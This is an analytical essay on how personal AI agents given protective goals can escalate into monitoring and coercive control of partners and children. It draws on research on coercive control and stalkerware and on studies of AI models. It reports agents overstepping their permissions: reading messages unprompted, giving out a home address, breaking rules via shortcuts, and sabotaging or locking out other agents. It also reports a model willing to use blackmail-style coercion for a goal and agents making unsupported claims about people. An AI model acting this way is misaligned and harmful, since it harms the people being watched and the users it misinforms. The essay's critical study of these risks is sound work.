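# When an AI assistant's duty to protect its user turns into control over other people

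## Personal AI agents and the people around their users

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one user over time and has access to that user's accounts, devices or sensors. Unlike a chatbot, which answers when someone types a question, an agent keeps working after the user has closed the app, and it can send a message, buy something or change a setting. The user is the agent's principal, a term from agency law for the person for whom someone else acts. Anyone else the agent affects, including the people who live with the user, is a third party.

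Some users want a personal AI agent to keep them or their families safe. This aim is a protective goal, whether the user gives it as an instruction or a developer trains it into the model. To pursue it, the agent usually needs information about other people, such as where a daughter is or what a former husband has written, and many of those people never agreed to provide it. Some of them are a danger to the user, while others are only the object of the user's worry or jealousy, and the agent can use the same access to messages, maps and cameras in either case.

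### What the agents can see and do

Large companies began selling these agents to the general public in the autumn of 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that reads a user's email, sends email if the user allows it, fills in web forms, negotiates prices and returns when something changes. Muse also makes unprompted suggestions based on what it has stored. In Meta's example, it recalls the dietary restrictions of a user's friends before sending dinner invitations. Users can connect apps including calendar, payments, health, shopping and smart-home services, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*.

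OpenAI followed on September 29 with dots, which *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects, and that the user sets its goals and decides what it may do alone. Google's Gemini can similarly draft, send and sort email, and can start a task at a set time or when a condition is met. Conditional tasks are important here because they turn a single question ("has she written?") into ongoing monitoring.

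An agent can learn where people have been without a tracking device. Fortune (2026) pointed out in January that Google's Personal Intelligence feature, which links Gemini to a user's accounts, could expose location histories from photos and Maps activity. Because photos usually show more than one person, a user's archive can also show where a partner or friend has been.

Meta says Muse is coming to its AI glasses, which would give the agent a camera and microphones. Two US senators, Ron Wyden and Edward Markey, have already called Meta's camera glasses "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders" (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). Google's glasses have a recording light and block capture if the wearer covers it, and they can redact the faces of people nearby (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers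 and the people around them*). The light does much less for someone who lives with the wearer than for a stranger on a train, who can walk away.

This access makes the agents more useful, so users face steady pressure to grant more of it. KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press story from October 2026, notes that agents work better the more they know about a user, and perhaps about the user's friends and family. Its main example is Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent a message saying Robb was there. Robb knew none of this at the time. He had granted an "always allow" permission and assumed the agent would still check with him. He said afterwards that it could have gone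 far worse if a stranger had turned up at the house of someone more vulnerable.

### Why most agents have one user

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "single-user assumption" for the way these assistants organize information and authority around one primary user. The assumption comes partly from how developers build the large language models behind the assistants. The standard chat format puts all human input under a single "user" role, whoever is speaking. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, then rewards the best reply to that user. Preference training commonly reduces people's judgments to one score, which can't represent two people in the same room who want different things.

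The product controls are also designed around the user. Muse's user chooses which apps it may open, approves sensitive actions, sees the full record of what it has done and can tell it to forget things. A separate program, the Sentinel, checks whatever Muse tries to send to the internet and asks the user when it needs permission. It doesn't ask the friend with the dietary restriction. A heading in OpenAI's announcement similarly describes Dots as "an extension of you".

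There are good reasons to build an agent that is loyal only to its user. A woman hiding from a violent man needs an agent that tells him nothing, and the law puts human agents under a duty of loyalty for related reasons. But an agent's loyalty to its user doesn't mean that other people have agreed to what it does. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026), which argues for richer observation of users, concedes that continuous audio and video also capture bystanders and that the primary user cannot consent for them. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* raised the same problem with an earlier OpenAI agent, asking what would happen to "your family's data" once a user had connected a calendar and a mailbox.

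### How other people become involved

The fullest map of the problem so far is the scoping review by Chen and colleagues, that is, a survey that charts what researchers have studied in a field without estimating how common or severe each problem is. They searched five databases for work published between January 2022 and September 2026, found 4,086 records and, after screening and some follow-up searches, kept 58 studies. From these they extracted 118 "risk instances". Each is a traceable case in which an assistant organized around one user came to involve somebody else, with an identifiable risk as the result. They found five pathways:

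- **Shared use.** Several people use the same assistant or account, at once or at different times, and can often see one another's history.
- **Interaction on the user's behalf.** The assistant stays tied to one user but writes to, negotiates with or gathers information from other people or their agents.
- **Shared infrastructure.** Users with separate accounts depend on the same memory, database or cache. In one case two people ran an application in separate sessions on top of a cache that did not distinguish between them.
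- **Information.** A person who never touches the assistant appears in the user's emails, messages, documents or photos.
- **Sensing.** A microphone, camera or headset picks up whoever is near the user.

Chen and colleagues count the first three as direct involvement and the last two as indirect. Of the 123 roles they coded, 100 were direct and 23 were indirect (15 through sensing and 8 through information). The indirect routes are more worrying for a person being watched, since she may have no chance to notice them. A personal archive can also reveal more than any single item in it. The review cites work by Minje Kim and Keeheon Lee on agents that combine scattered traces from messages, emails and calendars into sensitive inferences about people close to the user. Such an agent might infer from forty emails and a calendar that a sister is pregnant or that a partner is planning to leave.

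However, people in the review's "direct" category are not necessarily willing participants. The category includes 41 recipients and interlocutors, people who communicate with a user through messages or actions that the assistant handles. A woman whose partner has his agent text her every hour would presumably be included, although she did not choose this arrangement.

Only 6 of the 118 instances concerned households and families, against 31 in companies and other organizations, so the evidence is thin for the setting that matters most here. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating them as real-world rates. They also did not search systematically for industry reports or legal cases, so harm that came to light only in court could easily be missing. Two studies in the review offer suggestive evidence about close relationships, and in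 both, people monitored others without needing special spying software. In a 2026 study of shared accounts, Ji Eun Song and colleagues found that members used the visible history to check whether others kept the rules, and that private prompts about a quarrel later became ammunition in it. Shirley Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that parents inspected their children's histories and screened their prompts.

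Researchers had built or tested a response for only 32 of the 118 instances. They had proposed one for another 70 and recorded none for the remaining 16. Several of the working remedies filter out bystanders' voices or crop bystanders from the picture. These are sensible protections against accidental capture, but they help little when the user wants to hear the person in the background.

### Telling care from control

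Protection is action meant to reduce someone's risk of harm. Surveillance is sustained watching of a person's movements, messages, contacts or habits, whether or not it serves to protect anyone. Coercion means using threats or pressure to make people do what they would otherwise refuse. Coercive control is a pattern of monitoring, isolation, threats and rules by which one person dominates another, with or without physical violence.

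The American sociologist Evan Stark, who co-founded an early shelter for battered women, gave the last concept, coercive control, its present form. In *Coercive Control* (2007), he reframed domestic abuse as a "liberty crime", arguing that its core injury is the loss of freedom in daily life. He documents men who made women keep logs of what they ate and dictated how they dressed, spoke and worked. Fitz-Gibbon, Walklate and Meyer point out in *Criminalisation of Coercive Control* (2020) that others had described the pattern before him, including Dobash and Dobash in 1979 and Schechter in 1982. The British government's 2013 working definition of controlling behavior is close to Stark's. It covers isolating people from support, exploiting their resources, depriving them of the means to resist or escape, and regulating their everyday lives.

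Control is a serious form of abuse from the start. In *Coercive Control*, a research review, Stark and Hester (2019) insist that it "is not a type of violence", and they report that the level of control in a relationship predicts harms once attributed to physical abuse, including sexual assault and violence after separation. They also show that institutions miss this control when they look only at individual incidents. In Hester's research on policing in Northumberland, more than 96% of domestic-abuse cases dropped out between the call to the police and a conviction. Officers treated each complaint as new, so a man was no more likely to face a criminal sanction after his fiftieth offense than after his first. An AI agent that handles each request separately would miss the pattern for the same reason, because it would treat "Where is she now?" as an ordinary question even when the user had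 asked it two hundred times in a month.

Stark and Hester discuss researchers who fear that shifting the focus from assaults to something as intangible as "control" will undo the modest progress in policing assaults. Some also warn that abusive men could claim that they are the ones being controlled. An AI agent is badly placed to settle such a dispute because most of its information comes from one side.

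The same act can be caring or controlling, so it is more useful to look at its terms. Suppose a woman driving home through snow shares her location with her husband. She agreed to it (consent), she knows what he can see (openness), she can switch it off without repercussions (the power to refuse), and the sharing stops when she gets home (an end point). Changing any one of these terms changes the relationship, even if the technology stays the same. If he turned the sharing on without telling her, it is surveillance. If switching it off means a night of accusations, her consent means very little. If the sharing never ends, she has to account for every detour.

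Applying these tests takes judgment. Fear can make people say yes, so a recorded "yes" proves little by itself. A young child is not entitled to refuse every safeguard, and a woman does not need her stalker's permission to save the threats he sends her. He sent them to her himself, and keeping them takes away none of his legitimate freedom.

### Who starts it, and whom it protects

Sometimes the user directs the control, telling the agent to find his partner, read her messages or keep writing until she answers. Sometimes the agent starts it, because it has a general instruction to keep someone safe and chooses the means itself. Muse has already intruded unprompted, browsing a writer's texts without consent, according to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*. Robb's keyboard sale is a mixed case, since he had technically allowed what the agent did but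 had not foreseen it. If the user is controlling, the agent should decline some requests, and researchers have begun to test whether models do. An agent that oversteps on its own needs tighter limits on what it may open or send without asking.

It also matters whether the agent is watching someone to protect the user from them or to protect that person "for their own good". Asking for the person's cooperation may be pointless or risky if they are the suspected source of danger. But if the watching is supposed to benefit them, someone can usually ask whether they agree to it. If the user would rather they didn't find out, it is much harder to believe that the watching is for their sake.

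### Three cases

A woman's former partner has threatened her, and she asks her agent to help keep her safe. The agent can read the messages he sends her and check the footage from her own front door, and she may have good reason not to tell him it is doing so.

A man says he worries about his partner and wants his agent to tell him where she is. She hasn't agreed to this, and he hasn't described any particular danger to her.

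A parent asks an agent to monitor their 15-year-old's messages and location for signs of harm. The parent has a duty of care, but the teenager has friends, secrets and a growing claim to run some of their life in private.

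## How a protective goal escalates into monitoring and pressure

The man in the second case may mean what he says. He worries about his partner, wants to know that she's all right, and has an agent that can find out. A few months later, she may have to account for every hour of her day, even though he never set out to control her.

A protective goal escalates in five steps. The assistant gets a vague instruction to keep someone safe, searches for information, notices something suspicious, monitors more closely, and then acts to change another person's behavior. Each step has a sensible reason, so it's hard to tell when protection became control.

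### From a request to a rule

Suppose his instruction is "make sure she's safe when she's out". It leaves open what she should be safe from, for how long and by what means. Unlike selling a keyboard, which is done when a buyer pays, keeping her safe always leaves the agent with more to do. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lawyer who asks an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. The assistant doesn't register that only the in-house team should see it, which leads to a privacy breach. The man's instruction leaves out far more than the lawyer's did.

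To work out what "safe" involves, the agent looks up where she is, who is with her and when she usually gets home. Gabriel and colleagues describe a trade-off in which an assistant that seeks too little information before acting makes serious mistakes, and one that seeks too much is less convenient to use. In the man's case, seeking more information also reduces his partner's privacy, a harm that falls on her rather than on him. He has already connected his messages, photos and the couple's calendar, so most of the searching needs no new permission. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* acknowledges that an agent that observes more becomes more useful, but also does more damage if it fails or somebody misuses it.

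An agent that watches the user's partner for signs of danger will eventually find something that could look like one. She gets home fifty minutes late on a Tuesday, deletes a conversation, or takes two calls from a number that isn't in the couple's contacts. These things are common in ordinary life, and an agent sorting email would have no reason to single them out, but an agent looking for danger has to decide whether each one is a sign of it.

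When the agent decides that a signal matters, it has a reason to monitor her more closely. It could ask her about the signal, but that would reveal the monitoring, and she might lie if she had something to hide. So it checks her location every ten minutes instead of once an evening, and sets a task to run whenever the unknown number calls.

Monitoring alone doesn't protect anybody, though, so a protective goal pushes the agent toward pressure. If the agent sees her phone on an unfamiliar street at midnight, she is no safer until somebody acts. The agent texts her to ask where she is, suggests that she share her location permanently, tells the man to call her sister, or cancels the taxi booked through the couple's account. Some of these actions might be kind if they happened once, but if they happen every night and she is punished for ignoring them, they are the monitoring and rules that make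 up coercive control.

Many jealous or frightened people do all of this without an agent. Using an agent mostly reduces the effort.

### When monitoring looks worthwhile

A simple model shows why effort matters so much. Suppose an agent monitors someone whenever

p × r × L > c + w × h

where

- p is the chance of harm,
- r is the share of the loss that monitoring would prevent,
- L is the size of the loss,
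- c is what monitoring costs the user,
- h is the harm that monitoring does to the monitored person, and
- w is the weight the agent gives to that harm.

The left side is the loss the agent can expect to prevent, and the right side is what the agent must give up to prevent it. The numbers below are illustrative and in arbitrary units, and nobody has measured them for a real agent.

Let r = 0.5, L = 10,000, c = 1 and h = 200. If the agent gives no weight to the monitored person (w = 0), it starts monitoring once p passes 1/5,000, or 0.02%. If it counts harm to her in full (w = 1), it starts at 201/5,000, or about 4%. If the chance of harm p is 1%, the agent would therefore monitor her constantly when w = 0 and not at all when w = 1.

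The low value of c is new. Following someone used to take days of a person's time or a private detective's fee. With c = 500, the threshold would be 10% even for a user who cared nothing about the person he was following. When monitoring takes little time or money, people lose a protection that nobody designed and that they may not have noticed they had.

A very large L defeats any fixed w. The threshold for p is (c + w × h) / (r × L), which shrinks toward zero as L grows:

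| Size of the loss (L) | Threshold at w = 0 | Threshold at w = 1 | Threshold at w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 4% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 0.002% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

A developer would have to set w at about 100 to hold the threshold at 4% when L is a million. This is a practical problem because protective goals are usually about kidnapping, rape or death, and a worried user can truthfully describe the possible loss as enormous.

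However, the result depends on treating h as a fixed, modest number. I don't think an agent should do so, because monitoring can also lead to a death. If the user is the dangerous one, the agent is helping him find her. A 2% chance of contributing to a loss of 10,000 is an expected loss of 200, the value of h used above. If h is instead written as q × L, where q is the chance that monitoring causes the catastrophe, the threshold never falls below w × q / r, which is 4% for w = 1 however large L becomes. High stakes therefore outweigh her interests only if the agent assumes that monitoring can't cause the catastrophe. But the agent has to estimate q mostly from what the user tells it, and a dangerous user won't volunteer the relevant facts. Fixed prohibitions on certain acts would avoid this calculation.

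No real model is known to use this formula, but at least one makes a similar trade-off. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) paired 14 goals with 18 harmful acts and made a model choose between committing the harm and losing the goal. One goal was to spare a user a life-threatening injury, and one harm was threatening to reveal a person's affair unless the person complied with a demand. They measured the importance of each goal and the severity of each harm separately, and found that the sum of the two explained about 56% of the variation in choices on pairs held back from the analysis. Including the type of harm, such as coercion or deception, raised this only to 59%, which is evidence that the model did not treat any whole category, coercion included, as off limits.

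The test used Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, and its forced choice left out the mild options a household agent would have. The researchers also put 94 of the conflicts into a simulated mailbox. The model took the harmful action in 45.3% of runs when the prompt stated the facts and the harmful option, but in 2.8% when it had to find the facts and work out what to do. The lower rate is only partly reassuring, because in 84% of the mailbox runs the model reached neither the harmful act nor a refusal. A more capable agent would probably reach that choice more often.

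### What a suspicious signal is worth

The formula needs a value for p, and in practice much of it will come from signals like the late return on Tuesday. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 partners are dangerous, and that a detector catches 90% of dangerous partners and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It flags 9 of the 10 dangerous partners and about 50 of the 990 harmless ones. Only about 15% of the people it flags are dangerous, although "90% accurate" makes the detector sound reliable enough to act on.

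Yet 15% is well above the 4% threshold, so an agent that gave full weight to the partner, and had rightly left her alone at 1%, would start watching her after a single flag. If it then counted a second flag as independent evidence, its estimate would jump to about 77%, which is correct only if the two flags are independent. If the agent had just reread the same odd text message, or read a second message about the same quarrel, the estimate should still be close to 15%, but the agent would be confident enough to justify a confrontation.

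If the detector checks every week and its errors are independent, a harmless partner's chance of being flagged at least once rises to about 93% within a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). By then the detector has flagged virtually all 10 dangerous partners and about 921 harmless ones, so a partner flagged at some point in the year has about a 1% chance of being dangerous, the same as before any checks. Real errors wouldn't be fully independent, because a detector that misreads one woman's sarcasm will misread it again. Fewer people would get a false flag, but the same people would get them repeatedly.

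Warnings can still be useful to a user in danger. The former partner of the woman in the first case has already threatened her, so he is more likely to be dangerous than a partner picked at random from the 1,000. If 300 of 1,000 people in his position were dangerous, the same detector's warnings would be right about 89% of the time. Her agent would also have grounds for close attention before any warning, since 30% is far above the threshold. A specific threat can therefore increase the reliability of a warning more than a considerably better detector can. The detector would still miss one dangerous person in ten on any given check, so a clean result shouldn't persuade her to open the door.

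### Why the process rarely stops by itself

After one flag and one clean week, the estimate in the example drops from 15% to about 2%. That should correct a false alarm, and an agent that gave full weight to the partner would stop. A protective agent probably wouldn't, but the arguments for this below don't rest on measurements of household agents.

A week without incident is consistent with a harmless partner, but also with a dangerous one who is being careful. An agent that has begun to suspect concealment can explain away any amount of good behavior, and even a harmless partner may become dangerous later. The agent can therefore fail at the goal "keep her safe" but never complete it, and no uneventful period, however long, proves that it should stop monitoring the partner.

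Missed dangers also attract more blame than false alarms. If an agent overlooks a real threat, the user suffers, and the developer may face a lawsuit and bad press. If it wrongly flags a partner, most of the harm falls on her. She doesn't rate the agent's answers, and the user may never learn that the alarm was false. A developer who responds to these incentives will make the detector more sensitive. Suppose it now catches 99% of dangerous partners but wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. The developer can advertise that the product misses almost nothing, even though the share of flagged people who are dangerous has fallen from 15% to about 5%.

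Finally, the partner's wish for privacy starts to look like evidence that she is dangerous. She switches off location sharing, and the agent logs it. If 60% of dangerous partners do this and 50% of harmless ones do, it should raise the estimated chance that she is dangerous only from 1% to 1.2%. A suspicious user will probably read more into it, and an agent that takes its cues from him may too. Monitoring also changes the behavior it is supposed to measure, because a woman who knows that her partner reads her messages will delete more of them and tell him less. If that doubles the false-flag rate to 10%, only about 8% of flagged partners are dangerous.

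### Side effects and instrumental goals

AI safety researchers have studied both halves of this problem for years, mostly with robots and simulated worlds in mind. In this literature, a side effect is damage an agent does because its goal leaves something out. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) uses a standard example, which it traces to Amodei and colleagues, of a robot whose only goal is to clean a room. In the formula above, the partner's loss of privacy is the side effect, and w = 0 means the goal leaves it out.

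Most of the remedies that the 2019 paper reviews are meant to minimize the agent's overall impact on its environment. That works poorly here because secretly reading someone's messages changes almost nothing in the environment, whereas asking her about them could change the whole relationship. An agent that minimized its impact might well prefer to spy. Methods that consider other agents directly, including the 2019 paper's own method and the one in *Be Considerate* (2021), come closer to the term w × h. But the 2019 method projects certain rewards the agent receives onto others, which works poorly for surveillance because an AI agent loses nothing comparable when someone reads its logs. It would have to learn from people how being watched harms them.

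The instrumental convergence thesis holds that capable agents will tend to pursue certain intermediate aims, called instrumental goals, because they help with nearly any further goal. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which looks for such tendencies in a language model, lists self-preservation, acquiring resources and avoiding interruption as the usual candidates. For an agent whose goal is to protect a person, access to her plays the same role. Knowing where she is and being able to influence where she goes would help against a car crash, a stalker or an overdose, so the agent has a reason to seek both before it knows what the danger is.

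Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defenses of the instrumental convergence thesis don't establish the strong version needed to show that AI systems would disempower humanity. The household argument, however, requires only that watching and steering people is often useful for keeping them safe, which hardly anyone would dispute. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) objects more directly, predicting that alignment training will make it "increasingly unlikely" that an agent with a harmless objective will carry out a plan that overtly harms somebody. That may be right about overt harm, but few steps in the escalation look overtly harmful when the agent takes them one at a time.

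The best evidence on when agents break rules for instrumental reasons comes from *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which gave ten models seven office tasks on a computer. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Blocking the official route raised the rate from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210. Describing the task as critical instead left the rate unchanged.

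The finding on stakes only partly counts against the worry about a large L. When the researchers raised the stakes, they left the official route open, so the agent could succeed without breaking a rule. They never tested critical stakes with a blocked route. In a home, the official route is to ask the partner, and she blocks it by saying no. Agents in the study usually tried the official route before the shortcut, and an agent in a home would probably do the same, asking for her location before working it out from photos. In an encouraging follow-up with the official route blocked, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 repeat runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report that they were stuck.

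As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to test directly whether a protective goal escalates into monitoring and then pressure. Jaipersaud and Creager come nearest, but they test single choices. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier tests of blackmail, and *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests unprompted reports about users at work. Neither kind of test involves an agent watching a relative more and more closely. Chen and colleagues separate risks that a study demonstrated from "conceptual" ones, which researchers inferred from examples or analysis. For now, the full five-step sequence is conceptual. A direct test would place an agent in a simulated household with a harmless partner for several months and record whether the agent's checks became more frequent or more intrusive.

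### Two agents in one home

Now suppose both partners have an agent, and each has asked it for protection from the other. She turns off location sharing because his agent checks it too often. His agent flags the change and starts watching the joint bank account. Her agent notices the new logins and advises her to move her savings, which his agent then flags as preparation for leaving. Each side's precautions look like warning signs to the other, even if both people were only nervous at first.

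Political scientists call this a security dilemma, and Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had AI models play one. In each round, two agents chose between attacking and doing nothing. Attacking a passive opponent was the best outcome, and doing nothing while the other attacked was the worst. Of 80 games, 65% ended in an attack, and all but one of those attacks came in the first round, before either side had done anything to provoke it. GPT-5's reasoning in one game was that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". Adding a third agent raised the share of games ending in an attack to 81.3%, which is relevant to a home where a teenager also has an agent. Letting the agents exchange messages in the two-agent game cut the share from 65% to 42.5%. The result depends heavily on the model, since Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked in the basic two-agent game. It also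 depends on payoffs that made a surprise attack attractive, which most couples don't face.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that became hostile without any such payoffs. Researchers gave three copies of a model incompatible instructions for the same piece of software and told none of them about the others. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. Most runs with two older models either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never settled, whereas 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But in some of those runs, an agent locked the others out before the truce. In a home, a lockout before the truce would matter a great deal, since it might keep a person out of her bank account when she needs it.

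More ordinary failures are also likely. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where people's requests competed for a shared computing budget, clinic calendar, group order or booking, or queue for software changes. It compared a single coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each person had a separate agent, with and without messaging. Even with messaging, teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. With the computing budget, for example, Claude Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible result, against 64% for an Opus 5 coordinator. Some GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent several times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

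The group orders and bookings are closest to family life. One person had a request, such as ordering only a side dish or, in some scenarios, eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the teams did. The usual problem was timing. Somebody nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view at the decisive moment in only 47–67% of cases. In most runs, at least one agent also made an edit that went against the request. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made a claim about a person that its information didn't support. However, Claude Opus 5 judged all of these runs, including its own, and the researchers didn't check its verdicts against human ones.

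This evidence is indirect, because Paliskara and colleagues had agents compete for resources and didn't ask any of them to protect one user from another. But unsupported claims about people would be especially damaging between suspicious partners. If his agent wrongly tells hers that he has been drinking, her agent has a new warning sign, possibly without any indication of how weak the evidence is.

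One of the researchers' remedies would carry over easily to households. When the software made an agent read its waiting messages before placing an order, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% on a plain rerun. The software could likewise make a household agent read the other person's explanation before acting on a suspicion. Replacing both agents with a single coordinator would be much riskier. A couple planning a holiday would probably do better with one shared agent, but a woman planning to leave a violent man can't safely share an agent with him.

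## What research on partner surveillance shows about tools sold for safety

Household agents are too new for anyone to know how couples will use them, but people have been monitoring their partners through phones, shared accounts and tracking apps for well over a decade. Researchers have interviewed victims, read the forums where people swap advice, and counted the apps. They call this intimate-partner surveillance, which means monitoring a current or former partner's location, messages, accounts or contacts without free consent. Much of it relies on products that companies offer to keep children, relatives or phones safe.

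### Apps with two uses

In 2018, Rahul Chatterjee and colleagues looked for apps that an abuser could find with a simple search. They entered phrases an abuser might type into an app store, added the store's suggested searches, and repeated the process with those. A machine-learning classifier sorted the results by their descriptions, and the researchers checked samples by hand. Some of the apps were openly spyware, but most were dual-use apps, meaning software with a legitimate purpose, such as locating a child, that people can easily use to spy on a partner.

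Chatterjee and colleagues also found that antivirus and anti-spyware products failed to flag the dual-use apps as a threat. Security software looks for programs that do something they shouldn't, but a dual-use app such as a family locator works as described.

Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues (2022), in *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, extended the method to 15 languages and 27 countries. They searched Google Play for 47 days in the spring of 2020 and collected 51,868 apps. They checked 350 apps per language by hand and identified 854 different dual-use apps. Only three openly advertised that they could be used on a partner.

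They estimated that the whole collection contained 3,988 dual-use apps. They say they multiplied the 8,226 apps that the classifier flagged by 41.7%, the average share of flagged apps that were dual-use. That gives about 3,430, so three to four thousand is a safer estimate. Both figures leave out the dual-use apps that the classifier missed.

Google Play had improved since 2018, at least in English. Searches set to the United States found 563 dual-use apps, down from 2,473 two years earlier, and 83% of the earlier apps were gone. Almansoori and colleagues suggest that Google's August 2020 policy against stalkerware may be part of the reason, but their search ended in June, so the policy can't easily explain why they found fewer apps.

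Google Play also blocked some searches that openly mentioned tracking a partner, including 23 of the researchers' 41 starting phrases in English. It blocked none of the starting phrases in nine of the 15 languages, and it sometimes suggested such searches itself, including the Spanish "rastrear a tu esposo" (track your husband).

The most instructive result for AI agents is that researchers couldn't reliably identify dual-use apps from their code. They used 1,333 apps that mostly had similar functions. Their best classifier found 70% of the dual-use apps, but 40% of its flags were wrong. When they adjusted it to find 96%, the share of wrong flags rose to 60%. It wrongly flagged a phone finder that only responds to claps and whistles, because that app asks for powerful permissions to stop a thief from removing it. Since code can't reliably show whether an app could be used for spying, it also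 can't show whether somebody is using the app that way.

### People who already have the password

Few people who spy on their partners are skilled hackers. Freed, Palmer and colleagues (2018), in *A Stalker's Paradise*, held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors of partner abuse in New York City and interviewed 50 professionals, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. In many of the attacks they heard about, the abuser logged in and used the same menus as any other user. They call this person a "UI-bound adversary" (UI stands for user interface).

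Abusers often owned the victim's phone. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought and paid for the device, and 27 described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, in many cases through a family phone plan. Abusers also commonly gained access through passwords that victims had shared while the relationship was still good, which 28 participants described. The researchers heard 47 accounts of tracking through location services, including lost-phone finders and parental trackers.

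By contrast, the researchers heard of only three confirmed cases of spyware. Fifteen participants suspected it, and some may well have been right, since no participant had used antivirus software to check. All the survivors were women who had sought help at the city's support centers, and most had left the relationship. The counts therefore show how abusers get access, but not how common each method is among couples in general.

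Abusers also used children's phones to monitor their partners. Freed and colleagues heard of at least ten cases in which an abuser gave a device to a child he shared with the victim. After a separation, a father may be entitled to call his daughter, and the mother may have no right to take the phone away, even if he uses it to find out what happens in her home. This complicates the case of the parent who wants an agent to monitor a 15-year-old, because a teenager's messages and location also reveal a good deal about the other parent, who may be the real target.

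### The reasons people give

Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020), in *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, studied people who monitor their partners. They identified five forums where users discussed how to monitor a partner, three of them about investigating infidelity, and classified the methods that users had tried or recommended.

Forum members who gave advice had usually heard only one side of the story and couldn't question the partner. An agent would be in much the same position, although its developer can train it to respond differently.

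*So-called privacy breeds evil*, an analysis of 556 stories from infidelity forums, describes users who boasted about monitoring a partner, advised others on avoiding detection or asked what to do next. The researchers used these stories to describe four stages in how a person's approach to surveillance changes, partly to find points where someone could safely intervene. The title quotes a view of privacy as a sign of wrongdoing, and a suspicious AI agent might see a rejection of location sharing the same way.

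However, people on these forums were already suspicious, and they mostly feared an affair rather than danger. *Smarter homes, smarter surveillance?* (Dereymaeker, Schokkenbroek and colleagues, 2024) is more informative about ordinary couples. It reports a fall 2022 survey of adults in Flanders, Belgium, including 683 with a partner. Of these, 14.3% had used an app or other software at least once to see where their partner was, and 17.9% had looked through their partner's phone without permission. Among the 159 who had a smart camera or doorbell, 26.4% had used a camera to watch what their partner was doing.

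Those who had monitored a partner rated possible motives from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The averages for parents who had monitored a child are shown where the question was the same:

| Motive | Partners | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 3.25 | 2.84 |
| Running the household efficiently | 3.19 | 3.26 |
| Protecting the other person from people with bad intentions | 2.65 | 4.13 |
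| Wanting oversight or control | 2.44 | 3.72 |
| Not trusting the partner enough | 2.13 | not asked |

Dereymaeker and colleagues argue that research has focused too much on malicious motives, and the low score for distrust supports this. But protection, the motive most relevant here, scored below the midpoint among partners. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have come up with a caring reason only after the monitoring. Of the partners, 7.9% said they would want their monitoring to stay secret, less than half the share who had searched a phone without permission.

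A man who tells his agent that he's worried about his partner may be sincere, but his statement is weak evidence of that, because a man who wanted to control her would probably say the same thing.

### Sold for children, used on partners

Stalkerware usually means software that lets someone secretly monitor another person through their phone. Citizen Lab's *The Predator in Your Pocket*, a study of eight such products, defines it by how it is used, so an app sold for monitoring children or employees, or a friend-finding feature built into a phone, becomes stalkerware when someone uses it to abuse a partner. The study also found that most of the companies referred extensively to spying on spouses in their blogs and other material aimed at search engines. One had hidden text about it in its website's code, where search engines would pick it up.

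Vendors have good reason to market their tools as child-safety products. In *I thought I'd been microchipped*, Franks (2024) reported for Sky News that 14 of 18 apps flagged by security companies as common stalkerware were advertised as parental control. Because the list included only apps already under suspicion, it doesn't show that most parental-control apps are stalkerware.

For *Surveillance Disguised as Protection*, Maier, Tanczer and Klausner (2025) searched the web as a parent might and chose 20 popular parental-control apps that were available only outside Google Play, then compared them with 20 apps from the store. One list of known stalkerware included 8 of the 20 outside apps, and a broader list included 16. More than half of the outside apps promoted monitoring dating apps, which have a minimum age of 18. Maier and colleagues call it speculation that the vendors expect customers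 to monitor their partners, but it's hard to see why else they would offer a feature that few parents should need.

Seventeen of the store apps had some safeguard against secret use, such as a permanent icon or regular reminders that monitoring was on. Few of the outside apps had one, and most disguised their name and icon. The safeguards they did have relied on whatever the person installing the app had typed in. Maier and colleagues also found that no app checked whether both parents had agreed.

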